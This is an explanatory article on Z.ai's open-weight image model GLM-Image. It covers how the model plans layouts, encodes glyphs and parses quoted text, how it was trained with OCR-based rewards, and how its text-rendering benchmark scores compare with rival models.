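# GLM-Image: how well it renders text and knowledge-heavy images

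## What is GLM-Image, and what did its makers claim?

GLM-Image is an AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The Chinese company Z.ai, known outside China as Zhipu AI until 2025, released it on 14 January 2026. The model has 16 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns in training, with 9 billion in the part that plans the picture and 7 billion in the part that draws it. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and run it on their own hardware. Z.ai promotes it mainly for text-heavy pictures, such as posters, slides and labelled diagrams.

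Z.ai released GLM-Image under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification with hardly any conditions. Two components from X-Omni, an older image model, keep their Apache 2.0 licence, which is nearly as liberal. DeepLearning.AI points out in *Refining Words in Pictures* that Z.ai has not disclosed the training data. Users without the hardware to run the model can pay $0.015 per picture through Z.ai's API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China's First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026) gave the price on release day as 0.1 yuan, which is about the same. Pictures normally measure between 1,024 and 2,048 pixels a side, though the API accepts sides as short as 512 pixels. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip*, Z.ai trained the model entirely on Huawei's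 Ascend chips.

### What Z.ai claimed

Z.ai's central claim for *GLM-Image* is fairly modest for a launch. In the model card that accompanies the download, the company writes that the model "aligns with mainstream latent diffusion approaches" in general picture quality and has "significant advantages in text-rendering and knowledge-intensive generation scenarios".

The model card does not define "knowledge-intensive". In its developer documentation, also titled *GLM-Image*, Z.ai gives posters, slides and popular-science diagrams as examples, and says the model can convey "the knowledge structure and core information" of such diagrams clearly and accurately. So the company is promising that the content will be correct as well as look convincing.

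Z.ai supported its claim about text better than its claim about knowledge. For text, it published scores on two public tests: CVTG-2K, which covers several short pieces of text in one picture, and LongText-Bench, which covers longer passages. Its documentation claims first place among open-source models on both. For knowledge, it offered sample pictures but no separate test score. The other scores in the model card come from general tests of how well a picture matches its prompt. One of these, OneIG-Bench, includes reasoning among the things it measures, but Z.ai gave only the overall figures.

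### Why image models misspell

Z.ai uses diffusion models, which make pictures out of noise, as its standard of comparison. To train one, engineers add random noise to a captioned picture and have a neural network estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The network is usually trained to minimize the average of (ε − ε̂)² over the whole picture, where ε is the noise at one point and ε̂ is the network's estimate of it. After many millions of repetitions, the network can start from pure noise and remove a little at each step until a picture that fits the caption remains.

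The training penalty is averaged over the whole picture, so a wrong letter barely changes it. Suppose that a poster measures 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and that the stroke that turns a small P into an R covers twenty of them, or about 0.002% of the picture. Leaving out that stroke adds almost nothing to the penalty, and neither does drawing a leaf slightly out of place. But people looking at the poster are much more likely to notice that "raspberry" is spelled PASPBERRY than that the leaf is misplaced. *FreeText* (2026) similarly notes that letters have to satisfy strict geometric constraints on their strokes and arrangement, and that one small typo can make a good picture useless.

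Compression adds to the problem. Latent diffusion models, the mainstream kind, work on a compressed version of the picture, in which fine strokes can disappear. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) presents a rival model that skips the compression and credits this with reducing distortions in its lettering. Spelling can also be lost when a model reads the prompt. The part that does this usually splits the prompt into words or chunks of words and turns each into a list of numbers, which captures a word's meaning much better than its letters. *TextPecker* (2026) describes loss of text information at this stage as the prevailing explanation of the problem. To counter it, GLM-Image has a separate glyph encoder, a small network that passes the letters to draw, character by character, to the part that paints the image.

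A network that can draw individual letters correctly may still put them in the wrong order. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) examines images in which every symbol is well formed but the text as a whole is nonsense. The proposed cause is that the network generates each part of the image mainly from the area immediately around it, which is smaller than a word.

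The errors have become rarer and subtler, and they vary between attempts. In August 2025, a contributor to the linguistics blog Language Log asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for a picture with a stack of books, and the spines named the authors "SMAKESPEARE" and "TONI MOEKISON" (*More on GPT-5 pseudo-text in graphics*, 2025). When the contributor asked again without mentioning the mistakes, the spines were correct. Errors are most common in small print. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026) shows that two well-known generators, Qwen-Image and Flux, make most of their errors on secondary text such as street signs and plaques. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (April 2026), a survey of the field, still rates text rendering as the weakest single dimension for nearly all models.

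### Copying text and conveying facts

Z.ai's claim combines two abilities, and a model can have one without the other. Text rendering means copying words from the prompt into the picture with the right spelling. A knowledge-heavy picture must also contain correct information. How hard that is depends on whether the prompt supplies the facts or the model has to contribute them itself, from its training or from a search.

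Take a classroom poster of the inner planets. With the facts supplied, the prompt might read:

> A poster shows the four planets nearest the Sun. From left to right, they are a small grey planet labelled "Mercury", a cream-coloured one labelled "Venus", a blue one labelled "Earth" and a red one labelled "Mars".

With the facts unsupplied, it shrinks to this:

> A poster of the four planets nearest the Sun, in order, each with its name.

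With the long prompt, the model may miscopy a name, as in "Vemus". It may also copy all four names perfectly but put "Mars" under the blue planet, which makes the poster wrong even though the prompt contained every fact. With the short prompt, the model may also choose the wrong planet, for example by drawing Jupiter in fourth place with a well-rendered label.

*TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents such mistakes. Asked for an image with GDP growth figures, the open-weight model Boogu-Image drew the requested 2.0% and 0.5% but attached them to inflation. In another picture, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro turned 2 TB of storage into 2 KB. The researchers also swapped blocks of text in finished pictures while leaving every word intact, an error that a test comparing only strings of letters cannot detect. Their score for correct text moved by 0.2 points out of 100,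 while their score for whether the words belonged to the right things fell by the full 100.

Readers can judge the facts in an image only if they can read it. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) therefore tests copying first and drops the models that fail before testing reasoning. The distinction between legible text and correct facts matters for GLM-Image, which leads Z.ai's own table for short text but scores near zero for both text and knowledge on one outside test of slides, charts and posters.

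The companies' own example prompts differ in how much information they provide. The one in Z.ai's model card asks for a magazine page with a recipe for raspberry mousse cake and spells out everything that should appear on it, from "Gelatin sheets 10g" to the four hours of chilling. One prompt in Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* reads only "Create an infographic that shows how to make elaichi chai", a cardamom tea, and leaves the recipe to the model, which can also use Google Search. Success with the cake page is therefore evidence that GLM-Image can copy text carefully and lay it out, but not that it could have come up with the recipe.

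Z.ai strongly recommends sending each prompt through its language model GLM-4.7 before it goes to GLM-Image. The language model can add facts missing from the prompt, so credit for a correct poster may belong to GLM-4.7. Rewriting can make a large difference, at least with other models. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a test of deliberately hard prompts, the strict score of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, with text fidelity among the main gains. Interpreting any GLM-Image result on facts the user didn't supply therefore requires knowing whether a language model helped write the prompt.

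### The rival models

Four open-weight models serve as the usual comparison.

- **Qwen-Image**, which Alibaba released in August 2025, is a 20-billion-parameter model. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens"* mentions lettering precise enough for PowerPoint slides as one of its aims.
- **Qwen-Image-2512** is Alibaba's update of December 2025.
- **Z-Image**, also from Alibaba, is much smaller. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) gives its size as 4 plus 6 billion parameters, against 7 plus 20 billion for Qwen-Image when the part that reads the prompt is included. It has a faster variant, Z-Image-Turbo.
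- **FLUX.2-dev** is the downloadable member of a family from the German company Black Forest Labs. Z.ai's January tables contain only its predecessor, FLUX.1-dev.

GLM-Image's closed competitors are three model families: OpenAI's GPT Image, ByteDance's Seedream and Google's Nano Banana. Users can reach these models only through their owners' services, and the owners do not disclose the models' sizes.

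Z.ai compared GLM-Image with GPT Image 1, which was already slightly dated at release because OpenAI had launched GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. Closed models have advanced considerably since then. By October 2026, *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) included GPT-Image-2, a version of GPT-Image-2.5, Seedream 5.0 and Nano Banana 2 Lite in its line-up. Any lead GLM-Image has over closed models in Z.ai's table is therefore over models no newer than late 2025.

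### Which model was "Nano Banana 2.0"?

The "Nano Banana 2.0" in Z.ai's table is not the model Google sells as Nano Banana 2, because the dates do not fit.

| Google's product name | Technical name | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | August 2025 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 20 November 2025 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 26 February 2026 |

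The November date comes from a Google DeepMind message in ForkLog's *Google Launches Pro Version of Image Generator Nano Banana*. The February date comes from Google's announcement, *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026). Z.ai released GLM-Image six weeks before that announcement.

The "Nano Banana 2.0" entry in Z.ai's table is most probably Nano Banana Pro. Testers and journalists called that model "Nano Banana 2" before its launch in November, as BGR's *Google Launches Nano Banana Pro AI Image Generator* recounts, and Z.ai may have kept the nickname. Z.ai also names Nano Banana Pro in its documentation as the leading example of the approach it wants to follow, so it clearly had that model in mind. An article from the week of GLM-Image's release, which survives in a repost as NetChoice's *Z.ai's open source GLM-Image beats Google's Nano Banana Pro*, makes the same identification in its headline.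 Most of the scores that can be compared match too. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues collected published results for Nano Banana Pro that include 0.779 on CVTG-2K and 0.949 on the Chinese half of LongText-Bench, which are Z.ai's figures for "Nano Banana 2.0" after rounding. On the English half they list 0.976 and Z.ai lists 0.981, so at least one number must have another origin.

Z.ai almost certainly did not test the Nano Banana 2 that Google later released. It very likely tested Nano Banana Pro, but this is unconfirmed, and a copy of the model card from August 2026 still has the old label. If Z.ai did test Nano Banana Pro, then on short text GLM-Image beat what was Google's best image model at the time.

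Later papers have also used the label, but not always with the same meaning. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) repeats Z.ai's long-text numbers under "Nano-Banana-2.0", five months after Google released the real Nano Banana 2. *HiDream-O1-Image* uses the same name for an entry with somewhat different scores. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) and *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* both list a "2.0" and a "Pro" as separate models, where "2.0" presumably means the February release. Anyone comparing GLM-Image with Google's models across papers has to check the date and scores behind the name each time.

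## How does it get letters and layout into the picture?

GLM-Image makes a picture in two stages. The autoregressive module, which Z.ai converted from a language model, turns the prompt into a coarse plan of the picture. The diffusion decoder then generates the picture from that plan. The decoder receives the exact wording separately, because the software copies every quoted phrase from the prompt and sends it to the decoder through the glyph encoder.

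Take a prompt for a shop sign with two quoted phrases:

> A wooden sign above a bakery door reads "FRESH BREAD" in large white letters and, below that, "Baked daily since 1962" in small ones.

Suppose that the user wants a square picture, 1,024 pixels a side.

### Planning the sign

Z.ai started from GLM-4-9B-0414, a language model it released in April 2025. Such a model turns the words of a prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings and passes them through a stack of layers. An output layer then gives every possible next token a probability. According to Z.ai's launch post of January 2026, the company froze the word embeddings so that training on pictures could not alter them, and replaced the output layer with one for visual tokens. The module therefore processes the bakery prompt much as a language model would, but it can no longer answer in words, so if a poster needs a fact that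 the prompt leaves out, the module cannot work it out in writing first.

The module writes semantic tokens instead. Each one is a code from a fixed list and stands for the rough content of one patch of the picture, such as wood grain or part of a white letter. Hugging Face's *GlmImage*, the documentation for this half of the system, gives the length of the list as 16,384 codes. The module writes them row by row from left to right, and each choice depends on the prompt and on all the codes before it:

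p(s₁, …, sₙ | prompt) = p(s₁ | prompt) × p(s₂ | prompt, s₁) × … × p(sₙ | prompt, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

This order suits sentences better than pictures. By the time the module reaches the lower half of the sign, the height of "FRESH BREAD" is already fixed, and there may be too little board left for the second phrase. So the module first writes a small version of the whole picture, about 256 tokens, which for a square is a grid of 16 by 16. It then writes the full grid, using the small one as a reference. According to the news site The Decoder, Z.ai did this because the model became harder to control when it generated high-resolution pictures directly.

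Hugging Face (2025) distributes code for running the whole system. For the bakery sign, the module generates 256 tokens for the small grid, then 1,024 for the full grid and an end marker. The code discards the first 256 and passes only the full grid to the decoder, so the small grid affects the image only through its influence on the full one. If the user supplies a picture to edit, the module skips the small grid.

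Each token in the full grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of the picture, so the picture's width and height must be multiples of 32. The decoder works on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the code copies each token onto four of them.

| Picture (pixels) | Full grid | Tokens in the full grid | Decoder patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 1,152 × 768 | 36 × 24 | 864 | 3,456 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
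| 2,048 × 2,048 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 16,384 |

The module draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a broad signboard in one picture and a narrow one in the next. Two default settings make unlikely choices rarer. A temperature of 0.9 slightly raises the odds of the likelier tokens, and a "top-p" of 0.75 limits the draw to the likeliest tokens that together make up 75% of the probability. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-Image*, a higher temperature brings more variety but less stable output.

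### Why semantic tokens?

Z.ai took the tokenizer, the component that turns pictures into codes, from Tencent's image model X-Omni. Geng, Wang and colleagues (*X-Omni*, 2025) built it on SigLIP 2, an existing vision network that describes each patch of a picture with a list of numbers. A second component replaces each description with the nearest of 16,384 stored ones, whose position among them is the code, or token. To decide which differences between patches were worth a separate code, the team connected the tokenizer to a small language model and trained it on tasks that require understanding pictures.

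The usual alternative to semantic tokens is a reconstruction code, trained to preserve the pixels. Two patches of the same plank in slightly different light may need different reconstruction codes, because a decoder must rebuild each patch exactly. With semantic tokens, both patches can share a code for wood.

In its launch post, Z.ai defends its choice of semantic tokens by reporting a training loss of about 3 for them, against about 7 for reconstruction codes. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the module gave the correct next token. A loss of 7 is equivalent to guessing among e⁷, or about 1,100, equally likely codes at every step, and a loss of 3 to guessing among about 20. Guessing at random among 16,384 codes would give a loss of 9.7.

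The comparison shows that semantic tokens are much easier to predict. This helps because the module predicts each token from earlier ones, so one bad token can lead to others. But a lower loss doesn't show that the pictures are better. A tokenizer that gave every patch the same code would bring the loss down to zero, and its plans would be worthless. Semantic tokens are easier to predict partly because they leave more out, and the decoder has to supply whatever is missing. To settle whether they help with spelling, Z.ai would have to train two complete systems, one with each kind of code, and count the misspelled words, but it has published no such test.

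A plan made of these tokens holds little information. Each token is one of 16,384 codes and so takes 14 bits, which means the 1,024 tokens for the bakery sign come to at most 1,792 bytes. The finished picture takes up about 3 million bytes uncompressed.

Large letters may remain legible after this, but small ones are likely to be lost. If "FRESH BREAD" is 704 pixels wide, each of its eleven characters gets 64 pixels, or the width of two tokens. If "Baked daily since 1962" is half as wide, each of its 22 characters gets 16 pixels, so a single token has to cover two neighbouring letters. A code meant to capture what a patch shows can mark it as small white lettering, but it is unlikely to distinguish "ai" from "al". According to Z.ai's developer documentation for *GLM-Image*, the decoder and its glyph encoder restore the strokes of the text.

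### Painting from the plan

The diffusion decoder follows the design of CogView4, an earlier image model from Z.ai. It is a transformer, the type of network also used in language models, and it works on a compressed version of the picture. For the bakery sign, the compressed version is a grid of 128 by 128 points with 16 numbers at each point. The decoder groups these points into the 4,096 patches in the table.

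Z.ai trained the decoder by flow matching, a variant of the noise-removal training used for other diffusion models. Let x₀ be a compressed training picture and ε pure noise. Training mixes them in varying proportions,

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε,

and the network learns to estimate v = ε − x₀, the direction from the picture towards the noise. To make a new picture, the decoder starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves a little way against its estimate of v at each denoising step, until t reaches 0. The default is 50 steps.

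The decoder uses the semantic tokens at every step. In its launch post, Z.ai describes joining them to the compressed picture "by channel", meaning that each patch gets extra numbers from its token and the number of patches stays the same. The decoder in vLLM, a software project for running large models quickly, instead converts each token into a list of numbers and adds it to the patch's numbers. The two descriptions are compatible, because multiplying a joined list by one matrix gives the same result as multiplying its two parts by smaller matrices and adding the results. Either way, each token is tied to a place in the picture, so the token for the top left corner of a signboard affects that corner first.

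The decoder does not receive the prompt. Wen, Ye and Liu (2026), who worked with the decoder at Tsinghua University, list its inputs in *Four-Step Text-Bearing Image Generation via Distillation with Local Response Regularization* as the noisy picture, the semantic tokens, the encoded letters and the current denoising step. The code adds only some information about the picture's size and cropping. Words such as "wooden", "bakery" and "white" can therefore influence the picture only through the semantic tokens. If the autoregressive module misinterprets the prompt, the decoder cannot use the prompt to correct the error.

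At each step, the decoder makes two estimates of v. For one it has the plan and the letters, and for the other it has neither. The software then exaggerates the difference:

v = v_without + 1.5 × (v_with − v_without)

This common technique, called guidance, makes the picture follow the plan and the requested letters more closely, but 50 steps then take 100 runs of the network.

The steps are unevenly spaced. The formula that spaces them, documented in a port of *GLM-Image* to Apple computers, keeps the noise level high for most of the process, especially in large pictures. For the bakery sign, noise makes up less than half of the mixture only in the last eleven of the 50 steps, and at 2,048 pixels a side, only in the last six. Diffusion models generally settle broad shapes early and fine detail late, so small lettering probably depends heavily on these few steps. Using fewer steps is risky.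 An ordinary four-step version that Wen and colleagues tested got most words wrong.

### The glyph encoder

GLM-Image still has to give the decoder the letters to draw. It does this with a Glyph-ByT5 encoder, a type of network introduced in *Glyph-ByT5* (2024) and developed from ByT5, a language model that processes text as single bytes. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character normally three, so letters are never merged into longer chunks, as they can be in an ordinary prompt reader.

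ByT5 receives the letters of a word but has to be trained on what they look like. For this, *Glyph-ByT5* generated up to a million images of text on a black background, in many fonts and colours. A separate vision network, which stayed fixed, produced a description of the text in each image. Training then pulled ByT5's output for a string towards the description of the matching image and away from those of other images. *Glyph-ByT5* also created near misses by replacing, repeating, dropping or adding characters, because the encoder has to register every letter to learn that "FRESH BREAD" doesn't match an image of "FRESH BRED".

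GLM-Image's decoder receives features with 1,472 numbers per byte, the same width as the smallest ByT5 model. If the encoder is that model, it has 217 million parameters, compared with 16 billion in the rest of the system. Z.ai's documentation says the encoder is meant to reduce "forgetting characters while writing".

GLM-Image gives the encoder only the characters to be rendered and doesn't assign them to boxes. In the original system, the encoder also received the font and colour of each string, and every piece of text had a box, drawn by the user or proposed by GPT-4. The part of the picture inside a box was guided only by the text assigned to it. GLM-Image's code encodes the two bakery phrases separately, joins the results end to end and places them in front of the 4,096 picture patches, so every patch can use every character. In vLLM's code, only the patches carry a position in the picture.

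So none of the decoder's inputs directly specifies that "FRESH BREAD" belongs at the top. The decoder has to infer this by matching the strings to the plan, which has room for eleven large characters in one band of the signboard and 22 small ones in another. That should be easy for the bakery sign. A diagram with thirty labels of similar length offers far fewer clues, so the decoder could plausibly spell every label correctly and still put some in the wrong place.

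### What counts as quoted text

The model card asks users to put all text that should appear in the picture in quotation marks, and vLLM's guide to *GLM-Image* repeats the advice. The marks have a mechanical function. The code from Hugging Face searches the prompt for four kinds of pairs:

- straight single marks: '…'
- straight double marks: "…"
- curly double marks: “…”
- the corner brackets of Chinese and Japanese: 「…」

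GLM-Image sends any quoted text in the prompt to the glyph encoder. If the prompt has no quoted text, the encoder receives an empty string, and any lettering in the picture has to come from the semantic tokens alone.

The search is easy to trip up, because a straight apostrophe looks exactly like a single quotation mark. Consider this version of the prompt:

> The baker's sign reads 'FRESH BREAD' and 'Baked daily'.

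The code pairs the apostrophe in "baker's" with the single quotation mark before FRESH, which shifts every later pair by one. It extracts the strings "s sign reads " and " and " instead of the two phrases the user wanted. Double quotation marks avoid the problem unless the prompt contains two or more apostrophes, in which case the text between the apostrophes goes to the encoder along with the correct phrases. The recipe prompt in Z.ai's model card has sixteen phrases in single quotation marks and works because it contains no apostrophes.

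The code can also pick up punctuation that isn't part of the intended text. One sample prompt in Z.ai's documentation asks for decorative text reading “OOTD,” with the comma inside the quotation marks, as is usual in American English. The code would pass that comma on as part of the text to draw.

The search does not cover quotation marks used in some other languages, such as the French « ». Soon after the release, a user reported on the model's discussion page that it could not write Polish (gileneo, in *completely fails at generating text in Polish*). A reply, evidently from the developers, explained that the model mainly supports Chinese and English and recommended quotation marks. The posted prompt already had quotation marks, but they were Polish ones („…”), which match none of the four patterns. If gileneo used the standard code, the glyph encoder received nothing, and the failure is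 weak evidence of how well GLM-Image writes Polish when the letters do reach the decoder.

All of this applies to people who run the model themselves. Z.ai's paid service may prepare prompts differently.

### Rewriting the prompt

Z.ai recommends using GLM-4.7 to rewrite prompts for better picture quality, and it refers users to a separate script for this. The standard code doesn't include this step and sends the user's prompt to the autoregressive module unchanged.

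When a language model rewrites the prompt, it can put quotation marks around a phrase that the user left bare, which sends the phrase to the glyph encoder. It can also describe where each phrase should go, which gives the autoregressive module a clearer basis for the plan. It can invent text too. If the user asks for "a bakery sign with a slogan", GLM-4.7 has to write the slogan before GLM-Image can copy it. Rewriting can also do harm, because any phrase that the language model shortens or corrects will appear in the image in its altered form.

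### Rewards for legible text

After the main training, Z.ai improved both parts with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates pictures and is adjusted to raise the scores they receive. Geng and colleagues explain why a system of this kind needs it. The decoder in their model, X-Omni, was trained to produce pictures from tokens that the tokenizer had extracted from real ones. In use, it receives tokens generated by the autoregressive module, including combinations that no real picture would produce. Before reinforcement learning, X-Omni misspelled text and distorted bodies. Training on scores for the finished pictures led the autoregressive module to generate tokens that the decoder could handle.

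The method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares several attempts at the same prompt. Suppose that four bakery signs receive scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.14. Each picture's advantage is its distance from the average divided by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

This gives +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the tokens of the first picture more likely and those of the last less likely, and limits how far each update can go. X-Omni's version also adds a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Geng and colleagues used 16 attempts per prompt and 200 rounds of training.

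GRPO requires the probability of each attempt. The autoregressive module already assigns a probability to every token. A flow-matching decoder normally follows a fixed path from a given patch of noise to a picture, so there are no probabilities to adjust. Z.ai trained the decoder with Flow-GRPO, which adds some randomness to each denoising step. The same starting noise can then lead to different pictures, and training can favour the steps that led to the better ones.

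Z.ai trained the two parts separately and with different rewards, which DeepLearning.AI lists in *Refining Words in Pictures*.

| Part | Reward | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive module | A vision-language model | How well the picture matches the prompt |
| Autoregressive module | OCR | Whether the text is legible |
| Autoregressive module | HPSv3, a model trained on human preferences | Visual appeal |
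| Diffusion decoder | LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity | Closeness to a reference picture |
| Diffusion decoder | OCR | Whether the text is legible |
| Diffusion decoder | A model that scores hands | Correct anatomy |

OCR, software that reads text out of a picture, provides the only kind of reward that both parts share. Sharing it makes sense because either part can ruin a word. The plan can leave too little room for "Baked daily since 1962", or the decoder can drop a stroke from a letter. Z.ai has not said which OCR software it used, whereas Geng and colleagues name theirs (GOT-OCR2.0 and PaddleOCR). The omission matters because the main tests of text rendering also use OCR for scoring, and a model can learn to produce text that suits a particular OCR program.

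Z.ai's reinforcement learning pushed much harder for readable text than for factual accuracy, because none of the six rewards checks facts directly. The vision-language model compares the picture with the prompt, so it could penalize a poster that puts a number from the prompt next to the wrong label. But if the prompt asks only for "the four planets nearest the Sun", a poster with Jupiter in fourth place loses points only if the model has learned the correct order and applies it when scoring.

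### Which part does the spelling?

Z.ai has not published tests with individual components removed, so the contribution of each one is unknown. Work on related systems offers some clues.

X-Omni shows that semantic tokens can carry a good deal of text on their own. It has no glyph encoder, and its decoder is a modified FLUX.1-dev. On LongText-Bench, which tests longer passages, the original FLUX.1-dev scored 0.607 out of 1 in English and 0.005 in Chinese, while X-Omni scored 0.900 and 0.814. Because FLUX.1-dev could write almost no Chinese, X-Omni's ability to do so must have come from the tokens and from training the system to use them.

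*Glyph-ByT5* offers evidence for the other route. It added its encoder to SDXL, an older diffusion model that had no semantic tokens, and spelling improved greatly. But that version was given boxes marking where each string belonged, so the gain may not carry over in full to GLM-Image.

GLM-Image combines both routes and scores higher than X-Omni in both languages. The glyph encoder may not be the reason, because the two systems also differ in their language models, decoders, training data and reinforcement learning.

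Since the model is open-weight, outsiders could test part of this without retraining anything. The standard code accepts a finished plan and a set of encoded letters as separate inputs, so they could have the autoregressive module plan a sign for "FRESH BREAD" and then give the decoder the letters of "FRESH BROOM". If the sign came out as BROOM, that would mean the glyph encoder determines the spelling, while BREAD would mean the plan does. Repeating this with smaller and smaller lettering would show at what size the tokens can no longer encode the words.

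The effect of GLM-Image's undisclosed training data is harder to isolate. Geng and colleagues name the public collections that supplied about 200 million images for X-Omni, and report that they chose 50,000 of their 180,000 reinforcement learning prompts for text rendering. No similar figures are available for GLM-Image, so its accuracy could owe as much to training on many posters and slides as to its design.

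## How accurately does it write text in Z.ai's own tests?

Z.ai published text scores for *GLM-Image* with its model card in January 2026. On CVTG-2K, which tests pictures containing several short pieces of English text, the model spells 91% of the words correctly, more than any other model in Z.ai's table. On LongText-Bench, which tests longer passages, it comes second in Chinese, at 98%, but only fifth in English, at 95%. Researchers outside Z.ai designed both tests, but Z.ai ran its own model on them.

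### Short text in several places

*Investigating Text Insulation and Attention Mechanisms for Complex Visual Text Generation* (Tai, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced CVTG-2K because earlier tests mostly required one piece of text per picture. Each of its 2,000 prompts specifies two to five text regions, which are separate places in the picture with their own words. About a fifth of the prompts have two regions, a fifth have five, and the rest have three or four. One prompt describes a travel brochure with the title "Explore Now" in large bold orange, the destination "Sunny Beach" in blue italics, the offer "All Inclusive", the price "299 USD" and, in cursive, "Book Today". OpenAI's language model o1-mini wrote all the prompts in English. They call for an average of 8.1 words per picture, and half specify sizes, colours or fonts.

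To score each image, OCR software (PP-OCRv4) lists the words it can read in the picture, and a program checks whether each requested word is on the list, ignoring capitalization.

word accuracy = requested words found / all requested words

A second score, edit similarity, gives credit for words that are nearly correct. It is based on edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one word into another.

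edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer word

Suppose a prompt specifies a sign with the word MARKET and the image shows MARKFT. The word accuracy is 0 because the word is wrong. The edit distance is 1 and both words have six letters, so the edit similarity is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Tai and colleagues call this score "normalized edit distance" (NED), although a higher value is better.

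Word accuracy doesn't penalize requested words in the wrong place or extra words, even gibberish. But OCR software can misread a correctly drawn word, especially in cursive, so even flawless pictures would probably score somewhat below 100%.

The prompts also suit GLM-Image's input format. Tai and colleagues instructed o1-mini to put the text to appear in the picture in single quotation marks and to use those marks for nothing else. All the requested phrases should therefore reach GLM-Image's glyph encoder. Users who leave out the quotation marks will probably get worse results than those in the test.

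### The short-text results

These are Z.ai's figures for GLM-Image and its main rivals.

| Model | Access | Word accuracy on CVTG-2K |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image | Open-weight | 0.9116 |
| Seedream 4.5 | Closed | 0.8990 |
| Z-Image | Open-weight | 0.8671 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Open-weight | 0.8604 |
| GPT Image 1 | Closed | 0.8569 |
| "Nano Banana 2.0" (probably Nano Banana Pro) | Closed | 0.7788 |
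| FLUX.1-dev | Open-weight | 0.4965 |

GLM-Image gets about 9% of words wrong, compared with 13% for Alibaba's Z-Image and 14% for its Qwen-Image-2512. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* puts most of the scores that leading developers report between 0.83 and 0.87, so GLM-Image, at about 0.91, was clearly above the usual range when it came out.

GLM-Image's edit similarity is 0.9557, which, together with its word accuracy, gives some idea of the kinds of errors it makes. Correct words have a similarity of 1, so the 8.84% of words that are wrong must account for the whole shortfall of 0.0443. The average wrong word therefore has a similarity of about 0.5. One wrong letter in a five-letter word would give 0.8, so the errors can't all be one-letter slips. If every error were either such a slip or a missing word, about three in eight would be missing words. GPT Image 1 makes more errors,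 but they are milder on average, with a similarity of about 0.64.

An experiment by Tai and colleagues suggests that GLM-Image's lead over Alibaba's models might come from training with a reward based on OCR. They trained the original Qwen-Image further with such a reward, using only four GPUs (the processors on which AI models run) and leaving the model's architecture unchanged. On the 200 English prompts that they had picked as the hardest, word accuracy rose from 0.631 to 0.879. Z.ai also used an OCR reward, on both parts of GLM-Image, which alone could plausibly explain a lead of five points over Qwen-Image-2512. The table is therefore weak evidence that planning with semantic tokens improves spelling.

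### Is the lead over Seedream 4.5 real?

GLM-Image leads Seedream 4.5 by 1.26 percentage points. The prompts ask for about 16,200 words altogether, so the lead comes to about 200 words.

Chance could produce some difference, because both models draw slightly different pictures each time. If each word were an independent trial, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.33 points. The lead is almost four times that, so luck would be a very unlikely explanation. But a model that gets one word in a picture right is more likely to get the others right too. In the extreme case, where the words in each picture are either all right or all wrong, there would be only 2,000 independent results and the standard error would be about 0.93 points. The lead would then be 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck. The actual standard error is between these two figures, probably closer to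 0.33, since most faulty pictures presumably have some correct words.

A bigger worry is that Z.ai almost certainly reused some scores from other teams, who may have used different picture sizes, settings or versions of the scoring software. Its scores for Z-Image, GPT Image 1 and the original Qwen-Image match those that *Z-Image* (2025) had reported two months earlier to four decimal places, and new pictures would be very unlikely to produce identical scores.

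Some of these differences are tiny. *Planning and Rendering in Concert* (2026) gives Qwen-Image 0.8301, against 0.8288 in Z.ai's table. Others are large enough to erase GLM-Image's lead. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a report on a rival model from Tencent, lists GLM-Image at 0.886, which would put it behind Seedream 4.5. A fair comparison would need one team to run both models with the same scoring software, preferably more than once.

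The lead also disappears in the most crowded pictures, those with five text regions, where Seedream 4.5 scores 0.9008 and GLM-Image 0.8975. The gap is about 15 words out of an estimated 4,600, so the models are effectively tied. Seedream 4.5 does about as well with five regions as it does overall, whereas GLM-Image does slightly worse. This could be because five phrases leave less room for each, and the semantic tokens carry little information about small letters. GLM-Image's overall lead may therefore not hold for a diagram with a dozen labels.

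### What 91% means for a poster

Since a single typo can spoil a poster, the user cares about the chance that every word is right. Suppose that a poster has ten words and that GLM-Image gets each one right with a probability of 0.9116, whatever happens to the others. The chance of a flawless poster is

0.9116¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Small differences in word accuracy add up over a whole poster. About 40% of GLM-Image's ten-word posters would have every word right, compared with 34% for Seedream 4.5, 24% for Z-Image and 21% for GPT Image 1 by the same calculation.

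The real figure for GLM-Image is probably higher than 40%, because errors are likely to cluster in certain images. The model may make several errors in small cursive lettering but none on four large signs. Difficulty seems to vary considerably between prompts, since Qwen-Image's word accuracy is 0.829 on the full test but 0.631 on the 200 hardest prompts.

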